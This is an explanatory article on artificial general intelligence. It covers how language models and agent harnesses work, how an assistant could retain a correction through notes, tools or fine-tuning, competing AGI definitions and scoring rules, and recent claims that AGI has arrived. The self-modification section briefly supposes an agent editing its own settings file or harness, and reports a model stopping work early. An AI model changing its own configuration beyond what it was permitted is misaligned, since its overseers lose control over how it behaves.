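# Artificial general intelligence: what it would require beyond current language models, and what any-format input and self-modification would add

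## Language models and the changes proposed to them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with the breadth of human ability. Researchers disagree about where the threshold lies, but several companies are trying to reach it. David Krueger, head of the organisation Evitable, names Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI in Scienceline's magazine explainer *From AI to AGI* (2026). The most capable general systems on the market are language models. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason and act.

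Two changes to language models come up often in arguments about how to reach AGI from them. One is any-format input, the ability to take in any kind of data (a scan, a voice message, the readings of an unfamiliar machine) without a component built for that kind. The other is self-modification, in which a system makes lasting changes to its own software or to the internal numbers set by training. Some people expect both to develop from current designs, and expect a system with both to be AGI or close to it. How plausible that is depends a good deal on how current systems already handle a new format or a new fact.

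### One request, from words to tokens and back

Suppose a firm that manages rented flats has an assistant built on a language model. An employee attaches a signed lease and types "File the lease for flat 14". The firm sorts its leases by the year they end, which is slightly unusual, and nobody has told the assistant.

Software first cuts the message into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A common word such as "lease" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four or five. Each token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reports a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries for a model in Gemma 4, its family of freely downloadable models. The attached lease also becomes tokens, even if it is a scanned image.

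The tokens then pass through a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The network compares the token's list with the earlier ones and mixes in content from each, taking more from those that match better. The token "14" means little by itself, but after a few layers its numbers also carry something of "flat" and "lease", so the network can treat it as an address rather than a price or a day of the month.

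Running every token through the whole network takes a lot of computation, so many developers avoid it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a "mixture of experts" transformer, which routes each token through only some of its parts. One Gemma 4 model has 25.2 billion internal numbers and uses 3.8 billion of them for any one token.

At the end of the stack the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of single steps:

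P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each x is a token and the bar means "given". (There are exceptions to the one-at-a-time rule. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* describes a Google DeepMind model that generates blocks of 256 tokens in parallel.) Current models often write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning is made of tokens too, which the later tokens can draw on.

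Everything the model can take into account at one time must fit in its context window: the standing instructions, the employee's message, the lease, and the model's own reasoning and answer so far. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the window holds up to a million tokens of input, or several long novels. A large window is useful only if the model can find things in it, and models have quickly improved at this. In one test, a very long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must retrieve the reply to a particular one. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 96.3% on conversations of between half a million and a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for OpenAI's previous flagship.

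### What training sets, and what stays fixed afterwards

The numbers inside the network are its weights, and training consists of adjusting them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. For each prediction, the training software computes a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting text well requires grammar, facts and some ability to reason, so the weights come to hold a good deal of each. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026), the company trained them on material from the public web, on datasets that were partly public and partly private,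 and on synthetic data, which other models had produced.

Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, so developers train it further to make an assistant that can do tasks such as filing leases. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether the code runs. Developers don't have to write out the right answer in advance, as long as the grader can recognise a good one. This is a large part of why models have improved so much at mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

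After training, the weights normally stay fixed. ChatGPT, for example, does not update its core weights directly from what users type, according to Scienceline. People on different continents may be using the same weights at the same moment. Even products that behave differently can share weights. Anthropic built Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same set but gave them different safeguards. On Fable 5, separate classifiers catch requests in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, and in Anthropic's own apps an older model answers those requests instead.

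### Agents, harnesses and modalities

A model only produces tokens, so it needs other software to move a file. To file the lease, the model writes a short structured text that names a tool and gives its settings, such as `move("lease14.pdf", "leases/2024")`. Ordinary software recognises this text as a command, runs it, and adds the result to the context. The model then takes its next step. A model that uses tools in repeated steps to reach a goal is called an agent. The software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness.

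According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, the model may keep reasoning while a tool runs, but the developer's application still executes the tool and keeps track of unfinished work. The harness may also let one model direct others. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that the company's most capable generally available model for technical work can spend days on loosely defined engineering problems and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand.

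Because the model and harness are separate, a company can improve either one alone, and outsiders cannot always tell which one caused a gain in performance. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reports that tasks on a web-browsing benchmark then finished 1.9 times as fast. This figure combines the effects of both changes.

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, image, sound, video or robot movement. Current models accept more modalities than they produce. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts text, images, audio and video but returns only text, and Mythos 5 also outputs only text. Text can include code, which can produce other media. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 making animations and educational videos with sound by programming them. Specialised models still exist, and the list in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, current to November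 2026, has separate entries for audio, music, video and robotics alongside the general Gemini models.

### What can change, and what survives the session

The assistant has filed the lease under 2024, the year it was signed. The employee replies that leases go under the year they end, in this case 2029. The effect of this correction depends on which part of the system can change.

In the simplest case, only the context changes and the weights stay the same. The correction remains in the context window, where the assistant can use it to file the next lease correctly. This kind of learning can achieve a lot within a single task. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out by trying things. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human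 baseline on 96% of the levels. But the context is lost when the session closes, so the next morning the assistant again files a lease under the year of signature.

The usual remedy is for the harness to let the model write the rule to a file, then load that file into the context at the start of every session. Notes are also used within a single long job, because the context window can fill up before the work is done. The older method is compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI says that each round of compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. Codex has therefore begun to let Astra carry notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

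Deciding what belongs in the notes takes judgment. In an exercise on Duke University's course page *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations*, students pick three facts or decisions from a session with a coding agent and choose where each should go: nowhere beyond the conversation, into the analysis notebook, into a file about the data, or into AGENTS.md, a file of standing rules for the agent. In the letting firm, "sort leases by end year" is a standing rule. The change of flat 12B's number to 14 is a fact about the data, and this morning's scanner jam doesn't need to be recorded.

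Notes remain after the session ends, and people can read, correct or delete them. They could also be given to a different model. But the assistant has not learned the rule. It has to read it again each day, and the rule takes up space in the context window alongside all the others. Old notes can also do harm. OpenAI warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in such files may cause GPT-6 Astra to stop work early, and strongly recommends auditing them.

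The assistant could also change its harness or code. It could write a small program that finds the end date in a lease and picks the folder, and install it as one of its tools. It could add a check that stops any lease from being filed under the wrong year. These changes also outlast the session, and they keep working even if the model never checks an end date again. Self-modification in the strict sense begins here, although the border with note-taking is blurry because a file of instructions that the harness always loads is arguably part of the harness. Such changes don't require exotic technology. Codex users turn on the new note-keeping feature by editing a settings file, and an agent with permission to edit that file could presumably do the same.

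Someone could instead change the model's weights by training it on a few thousand correctly filed leases, which developers call fine-tuning. The model would then tend to file by end year in every session without needing a note. But nobody could read the rule in the weights or simply delete it, and the training might disturb other skills. It would also require a separate version of the model, or at least a separate add-on, because the provider's other customers sort their leases differently. Firms can already fine-tune downloadable models such as Gemma 4. In ordinary use, a person decides to do this and runs the training; the model does not train itself as it works. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without forgetting, is one candidate for what AI still lacks, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière tells Scienceline that some people are betting on it.

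Finally, the assistant can stay as it is and help to train a successor. It might label the old leases, write the training code and compare the candidates. The new model would then learn the rule, while the old one would keep making its mistake. Models already routinely help in a limited way by supplying training data, and the synthetic data in Mythos 5's training came from other models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 has also designed and trained a model itself, in over a week of largely autonomous work on genomics. That model recognises cells with the same role in different species, and it outperformed one recently published in *Science* while being a hundred times smaller. It was a specialised tool, though, and far less capable than a new Mythos would need to be. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not seem close to being able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers,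 especially the senior ones.

### The systems in question

In December 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 close behind. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, ranks them in that order in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Which model comes first depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but call it bad at software engineering.

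It is still unclear whether these models can do a whole job, despite their high scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of capabilities.

Whether any-format input and self-modification would turn such a system into AGI is a separate question from whether present designs can lead to both. A transformer might accept every format and rewrite its harness every night, yet still fail at work that a new clerk learns in a month, in which case AGI would require something else. Or the two abilities might be enough, but only in a kind of network that nobody has built yet. Present systems have part of each ability. One Gemma 4 model already takes raw image patches and sound into its transformer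 with very little machinery in between, though engineers still had to provide for each of those formats. The letting firm's assistant, given the right permissions, can already rewrite its notes and tools, but its weights stay as its developer set them.

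## What counts as AGI

Whether any-format input and self-modification would be enough depends partly on the definition of AGI, and the same system can meet one definition and fail another. Some of the disagreement is about substance, such as whether AGI needs a body or long-term memory, but a surprising amount is about arithmetic.

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that would rival the human brain and could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote. The book, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. Its description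 of AGI includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system knew nothing about when it was created. So learning after construction was part of the idea well before there were language models with fixed weights.

### Success across all environments

Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of machine intelligence that did not depend on people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they took it to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

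Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more.

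A toy case with three environments shows how the sum behaves. The rewards are invented, and the complexities are absurdly small.

| Environment | K | Weight | Puzzle-solver's reward | Clerk's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a blinking light | 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Find the way out of a small maze | 3 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Run a letting office | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.35 | 0.18 |

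The puzzle-solver is rated almost twice as intelligent, although it is useless in the office. A program that simulated a real office would be many millions of bits long, so the office's weight would be almost zero. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language used to measure it, and a different language could reverse a ranking when the gap is this small.

Nobody can calculate the full sum, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the measure as a purely theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. By construction, AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, gets the highest score, but it needs unlimited computation. Legg and Hutter regard limits on resources as superfluous in a definition of intelligence, or simply wrong. Pei Wang instead defines intelligence as the ability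 to adapt to an environment while having insufficient knowledge and resources.

According to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Legg and Hutter proposed their measure as a basis for any test of AGI. The agent isn't told in advance what an environment's signals mean, so to score well it has to make sense of data that nobody prepared it for. This is about as close as any definition comes to requiring any-format input.

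### Learning quickly instead of knowing a lot

François Chollet, who created the first of the ARC benchmarks, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. A developer can make a system skilled at a task by training it on enough data made for that task, without making it any better at handling new ones. In 2019 he proposed an alternative, which *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) summarises as efficiency at acquiring skills. This is essentially the ratio of a system's skill on tasks unlike any it has met to the built-in knowledge and practice it needed.

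Suppose two assistants file leases equally well, but the first needed a single correction and the second needed fine-tuning on five thousand examples. They would score the same on a test of skill. On Chollet's view, the first is much more intelligent, at least if both began with similar knowledge.

Learning a rule within the context window counts under this definition, even if the weights don't change, which is why the ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant. The ratio also has no term for whether the skill lasts. It isn't obvious how to count trillions of tokens of pretraining in the denominator, or what the equivalent would be for a person, who inherits the results of evolution and then learns through childhood.

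### Measuring against people

Most other definitions compare the machine with humans. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd interprets this to mean that employers would rather hire the AI than a human for almost any job.

The word "most" is ambiguous because it could refer to wages or jobs. If work done entirely at a computer earned 60% of wages but made up 45% of jobs, a system without a body that beat people at all of that work would be AGI by wages but not by jobs. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a more explicit test for what he prefers to call "transformative AI". According to Fletcher and Khan, an agent passes the test for a given job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and the threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by money.

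Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) uses two scales, performance and generality, instead of a single threshold. A chess program, for example, can be superhuman in performance but completely narrow. Todd reports that a general system is "competent AGI" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" if it matches the 90th. The tasks include metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking. Todd counts among these the ability to learn from experience over longer than the context window allows.

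The framework that Burnell and colleagues published at Google DeepMind in March 2026 goes into more detail and does not declare a threshold. It lists ten cognitive faculties:

- eight basic ones: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning
- two that combine them: problem solving and social cognition

Evaluators would give the system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. They would give the same tasks, with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a marked weakness in even one faculty will be unable to do some things that most people can.

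A system's rating depends heavily on the group it is compared with. A system that drafted a lease better than most adults who finished school, but worse than most solicitors, would be above the median in the newer framework and below it in *Levels of AGI*.

So far the framework is a plan. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition leave large gaps. When they announced the project in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) also launched a hackathon to build the missing evaluations.

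### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a numerical measure. It requires an AGI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, both signed the paper, so the definition has support from people who agree on little else.

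To make AGI measurable, "A Definition of AGI" uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human abilities according to which test results tend to rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory, weights each at 10%, and adapts the kinds of test that psychologists give to people.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
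| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These are the latest published scores. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the same table. Some entries are surely too low for current models. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on inferring an unstated rule from feedback, and GPT-6 Astra would probably do better, given the ARC-AGI-3 results.

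The framework requires text, images, video and sound. Visual and auditory processing together carry 20% of the score, and working memory in forms other than text carries another 8%, so a system that could only read and write would score at most about 72%. The framework gives no points for accepting arbitrary new kinds of data. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, that are in the underlying theory but that Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out. They did so because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs.

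Current language models score zero on long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues think may be the most important bottleneck. The test uses everyday questions, such as "What was the conflict in the film I showed you last weekend?" and "Can you format the balance sheet to the standard we discussed this week?" A question about the letting firm's rule for filing leases by end year would also make a good test item.

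It is less clear whether the assistant passes if it writes the rule in a notes file and follows it every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such arrangements. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a huge context window or a search tool to make up for missing memory, and they suggest that a real memory might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the weights. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the harness, and accept any kind of memory that makes the information available when needed. They acknowledge, though, that a history quiz doesn't measure what a system remembers if the system can search the internet during the quiz.

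The approach of Burnell and colleagues seems better for judging what current systems can do, since an employer who gets correctly filed leases has little reason to care where the rule is stored. The suspicion is still useful as a prediction that notes will break down over weeks of accumulated experience, and one can test that without making it part of the definition. Under either approach, it matters a great deal whether that zero changes.

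### How the scoring rule decides the result

Psychologists supplied the list of abilities, but not the weights, the conditions for testing memory, or the rule for combining the scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that evaluators choose all of these, and that their choices can change whether a system counts as AGI.

A system that scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an ordinary average of 81%, which sounds close to AGI. Its geometric mean is zero, because that mean multiplies the ten scores together before taking the tenth root. Hendrycks and colleagues add the scores up, but they warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They advise publishing the ten individual scores along with the total.

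Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to build the warning into the number. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the less a high score can make up for a low one. Fourati averages the result over all p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

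He regards the 24% as an upper bound, because the ten scores it combines are ordinary averages. GPT-5's 60% for hearing, for example, combines full marks for speech recognition with zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing the sounds within words. A geometric mean over those parts would be close to zero.

The precise figure is less trustworthy than the general point because it depends on how zero scores are handled. A true zero would reduce the harsher averages to zero, so Fourati replaces it with a floor of one-millionth of a full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With a floor of one-thousandth, which seems no less reasonable, the geometric mean would double and the overall 24% would rise by about five points, without any change in GPT-5 itself.

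The rule also gives one ability a large effect on the score. If GPT-5's memory storage went from zero to 30% of the human level, its ordinary average would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would go from 16% to roughly 55%. So two evaluators who watched the same system do the same work could report very different distances to AGI if only one gave the assistant some credit for its notes.

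Fourati defends the harsher rule by arguing that human abilities depend on each other and that complex systems are only as good as their weakest part. This is partly right, since an agent that forgets its instructions can't use its mathematics for long. But a professor who has been blind since birth would score zero for visual processing, and therefore zero on the geometric mean, though nobody thinks that professor lacks general intelligence. An ordinary average would give the professor a sensible score, but it would overrate a machine with amnesia, which the geometric mean would penalize. No choice of exponent for the average fixes both problems, because the damage a missing ability does depends on which ability it is and what can replace it.

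If all ten scores are 100%, every one of these averages is 100%, whatever the weights. The choice of average matters only when a system's scores are uneven, as they are for all current systems.

### What the definitions require

| Definition | Input beyond text | Learning after training | A body | Paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Unfamiliar signals of any meaning | Yes, within each environment | No | No |
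| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | No particular format | Yes, but it need not last | No | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Whatever the jobs need | Whatever the jobs need | Depends how one counts "most" | Yes |
| *Levels of AGI* | Whatever the tasks need | Yes, as a metacognitive skill | No | No |
| Cognitive framework (Burnell and colleagues) | Vision and hearing, though not every sense | Yes, and it should last | Lists motor control as one kind of output | No |
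| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Images, video and sound | Yes, and it should last | No | No |

This definition does not require a body, a choice that others reject. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score, so a system with flawless cognitive abilities and no body would score 50%.

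Universal intelligence is the only definition that strictly includes any-format input, which its mathematics implies but does not state as a requirement. In the other definitions, extra formats are a means to doing particular tasks. Burnell and colleagues write in a footnote that a system may not need every kind of input to behave intelligently, although each additional one will probably help somewhat.

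None of the six definitions requires self-modification. Several require the system to learn, and two require the learning to last, but a system could retain what it learns through notes, a database, updated weights or a method nobody has thought of yet. *Levels of AGI* explicitly judges systems by their capabilities rather than their mechanisms. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that carries out all AI research and development without human input and produces markedly better successors. They say it could arrive before or after AGI.

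A language model would therefore not qualify as AGI under any of these definitions merely because it had any-format input and self-modification. Someone who thinks such a model would be AGI is predicting that the two abilities would in practice produce the missing competence.

### Is generality always relative?

Perhaps no definition could ever settle the matter. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the statement "this system is AGI" has no meaning until one has specified a set of tasks, a distribution that says how often each task comes up, a way of scoring, and a budget of time and computation. He then gives nine conditions that a system must satisfy relative to those choices. Breadth is the central one:

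P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task drawn at random from the distribution

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures one will tolerate.

The argument begins with a simple construction. Take any system that does one task well and another badly. If the distribution consists entirely of the task it does well, it passes, and if it consists entirely of the other, it fails. Hence the verdict depends on the distribution. This is true, but nobody would call a distribution with one task in it a test of generality. (The proof is also a little quick. Majumdar's conditions include benefiting from tools and from earlier experience, and a good score on one task guarantees neither.)

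A stronger version of the argument adds a few tasks the system can't do to a reasonable distribution. Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small changes can destroy a system's claim to be AGI. His proof supports a weaker claim, because the share of new tasks must exceed δ, the tolerated failure rate. If the tolerated rate is 5% and the system never fails on the present mix, more than 5% of the work must change to tasks it can't do. If it already fails 4% of the time, a change of just over 1% is enough. A small change can therefore disqualify a system only if its failure rate is already near the tolerated rate.

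The most useful result is that, over all possible distributions (ways of weighting the tasks) on a finite set of tasks, a system's lowest average score equals its score on its worst task. A system that does every task in the set well will therefore pass under every distribution, so doing them all well is a strict but meaningful standard. Majumdar instead takes the result to rule out any notion of AGI that is independent of the distribution.

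Whether a system counts as general depends on how much weight each task gets, especially when its abilities are uneven. If a system is excellent at mathematics but very poor at remembering recent events, the choice of weights determines the answer. The weights matter less as such gaps close, but someone still has to choose which tasks to include. Even the universal intelligence measure involves such a choice, because it weights each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and that weighting is odd by human standards.

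In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping "intelligence" as a yardstick and defining generality relative to a stated environment of tasks, as a model's expected performance over them. Two models can have the same average even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on hard ones, so the paper adds a measure of how success is spread over levels of difficulty. Generality is then one divided by that spread.

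By this formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond would be about eleven times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing models of similar overall ability, and someone still has to decide which tasks are difficult.

Majumdar also argues, from classic results on undecidability, that no computable procedure can correctly certify in every case whether a system is AGI, and that self-improvement that relies on a system certifying itself is therefore ill-posed. But a self-modifying system needs only evidence that a new version does better than the old one on the tasks at hand, which sampling can provide. If a version completes 300 randomly drawn tasks without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of tasks of that kind. As with other statistical evidence, this may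 not hold if the tasks change.

### AGI as a contract term

For several years the definition of AGI had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI since 2019. Under their agreement, Microsoft was not to benefit from AGI once OpenAI had achieved it, so someone had to decide when that had happened. According to Fletcher and Khan, leaked documents set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. This threshold has little to do with generality, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also generate billions. Fletcher and Khan add that a contractual threshold can reward delay and vagueness, since the date of a declaration matters to both companies even if the technology has not changed.

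Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement in October of that year. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several rights depended on it:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offering its models to developers through Azure, lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
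- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Its rights to models and products ran through 2032 regardless, and now covered models developed after AGI.

The arrangement lasted six months, until OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced an amended agreement on April 27, 2026, that replaced the trigger with fixed dates. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032; the licence was previously exclusive. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, and it leaves unclear what happened to the rights over research methods.

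## The view that AGI is already here

Four months after OpenAI and Microsoft took AGI out of their contract, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached AGI. He ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term.

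In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says OpenAI once expected AGI to be a moment that everyone would recognise, and that it hasn't turned out like that. He thinks OpenAI will "cross most people's AGI threshold" somewhere between the previous model and the next one. His main evidence is computer use. Until recently, an agent could work with a program only if someone had written a connector for it, and plenty of software has no interface for a connector to use. A model that reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard can in principle operate any program a clerk can, including, in the letting firm, a twenty-year-old accounts package whose maker no longer exists.

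He also considers fixed weights no obstacle, because it is a detail to him whether a system keeps its memories in the weights or on a scratchpad, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. He finds it "quite amazing" how well simply writing things down has worked. On this view, the assistant that rereads its filing rule every morning has learned the rule.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he credited Astra with the achievement. He also credited Nvidia's hardware. More than 100,000 Nvidia systems had trained the model, and another 400,000 processors were on the way, according to The Free Press Journal. Huang had made a similar claim in March about OpenClaw, an agent program, but had more recently called the milestone senseless,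 according to TechSpot. He offered no definition of AGI, and his company sells the chips, so his post adds very little to Brockman's case.

A month before Astra, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, put forward a subtler version of this view in a podcast episode, Achiam and Jaffee (2026), *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*. He suggests that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, because people get used to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years earlier. If he is right, the lack of the obvious upheaval people expected is not evidence against AGI, which makes the claim harder to test.

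### No human can do everything

The academic case is older than Astra and does not depend on it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, argue that language models already had general intelligence by reasonable standards. They start from an informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Their argument then goes roughly like this:

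1. Ordinary people have general intelligence.
2. No person can do every cognitive task, and nobody is free of error even in their own field.
3. So general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every domain.
4. A machine should count as generally intelligent if it has the breadth and depth that would be enough in a person.
5. Current language models have that much, and in many fields more than any one person.

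For the last step, Chen and colleagues use tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier, the level of the Turing test, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Above that is a superhuman tier of revolutionary discoveries, which can't be a requirement because hardly any human reaches it. Chen and colleagues place the leading models in the lower two tiers.

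A reader can reject the argument at the start by denying that anything, even a human, has general intelligence. In the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that Chen and colleagues set this view aside. But most people will grant the first three steps, which are enough to refute any critic who demands a machine that never makes a mistake.

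The fourth step is less secure. No particular skill is essential to general intelligence, but it doesn't follow that a system could lack any ability at all and still be generally intelligent. The things a person can't do are mostly things they haven't learned, and a solicitor who can't wire a plug could learn to do it in an afternoon. A system that keeps nothing from one day to the next without notes lacks a means of learning. David Duffy replies in the same discussion that some neurological patients can't recall earlier conversations either, and that such deficits don't show that they lack general intelligence. This seems right about intelligence, but an employer would still have trouble giving such a person most jobs, so the argument supports "generally intelligent" better than it supports "able to do what people do".

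Chen and colleagues answer several other objections by pointing to an intelligent being with the same limitation. They argue that intelligence doesn't require much movement, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They also argue that a system need not set its own goals, since the Oracle of Delphi only answered when consulted. Daniel Story notices that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, yet call it "anthropocentric bias" to ask for the ones that involve a body. Will Conner thinks they dismiss the objection about goals too quickly, because forming new goals in unfamiliar situations is plausibly part of what makes intelligence general.

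Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to relying on behaviour as evidence of intelligence. An enormous look-up table could in principle hold a good reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call it intelligent. When people infer intelligence from what another person says, they also know that a human brain produced it, and Maudlin thinks taking such facts into account is sound reasoning, not bias. His example shows that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence. It is a less serious problem for the claim that AGI is already here, because definitions such as the one in *Levels of AGI* are based on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. A look-up table that could run an office would therefore be AGI for most practical purposes.

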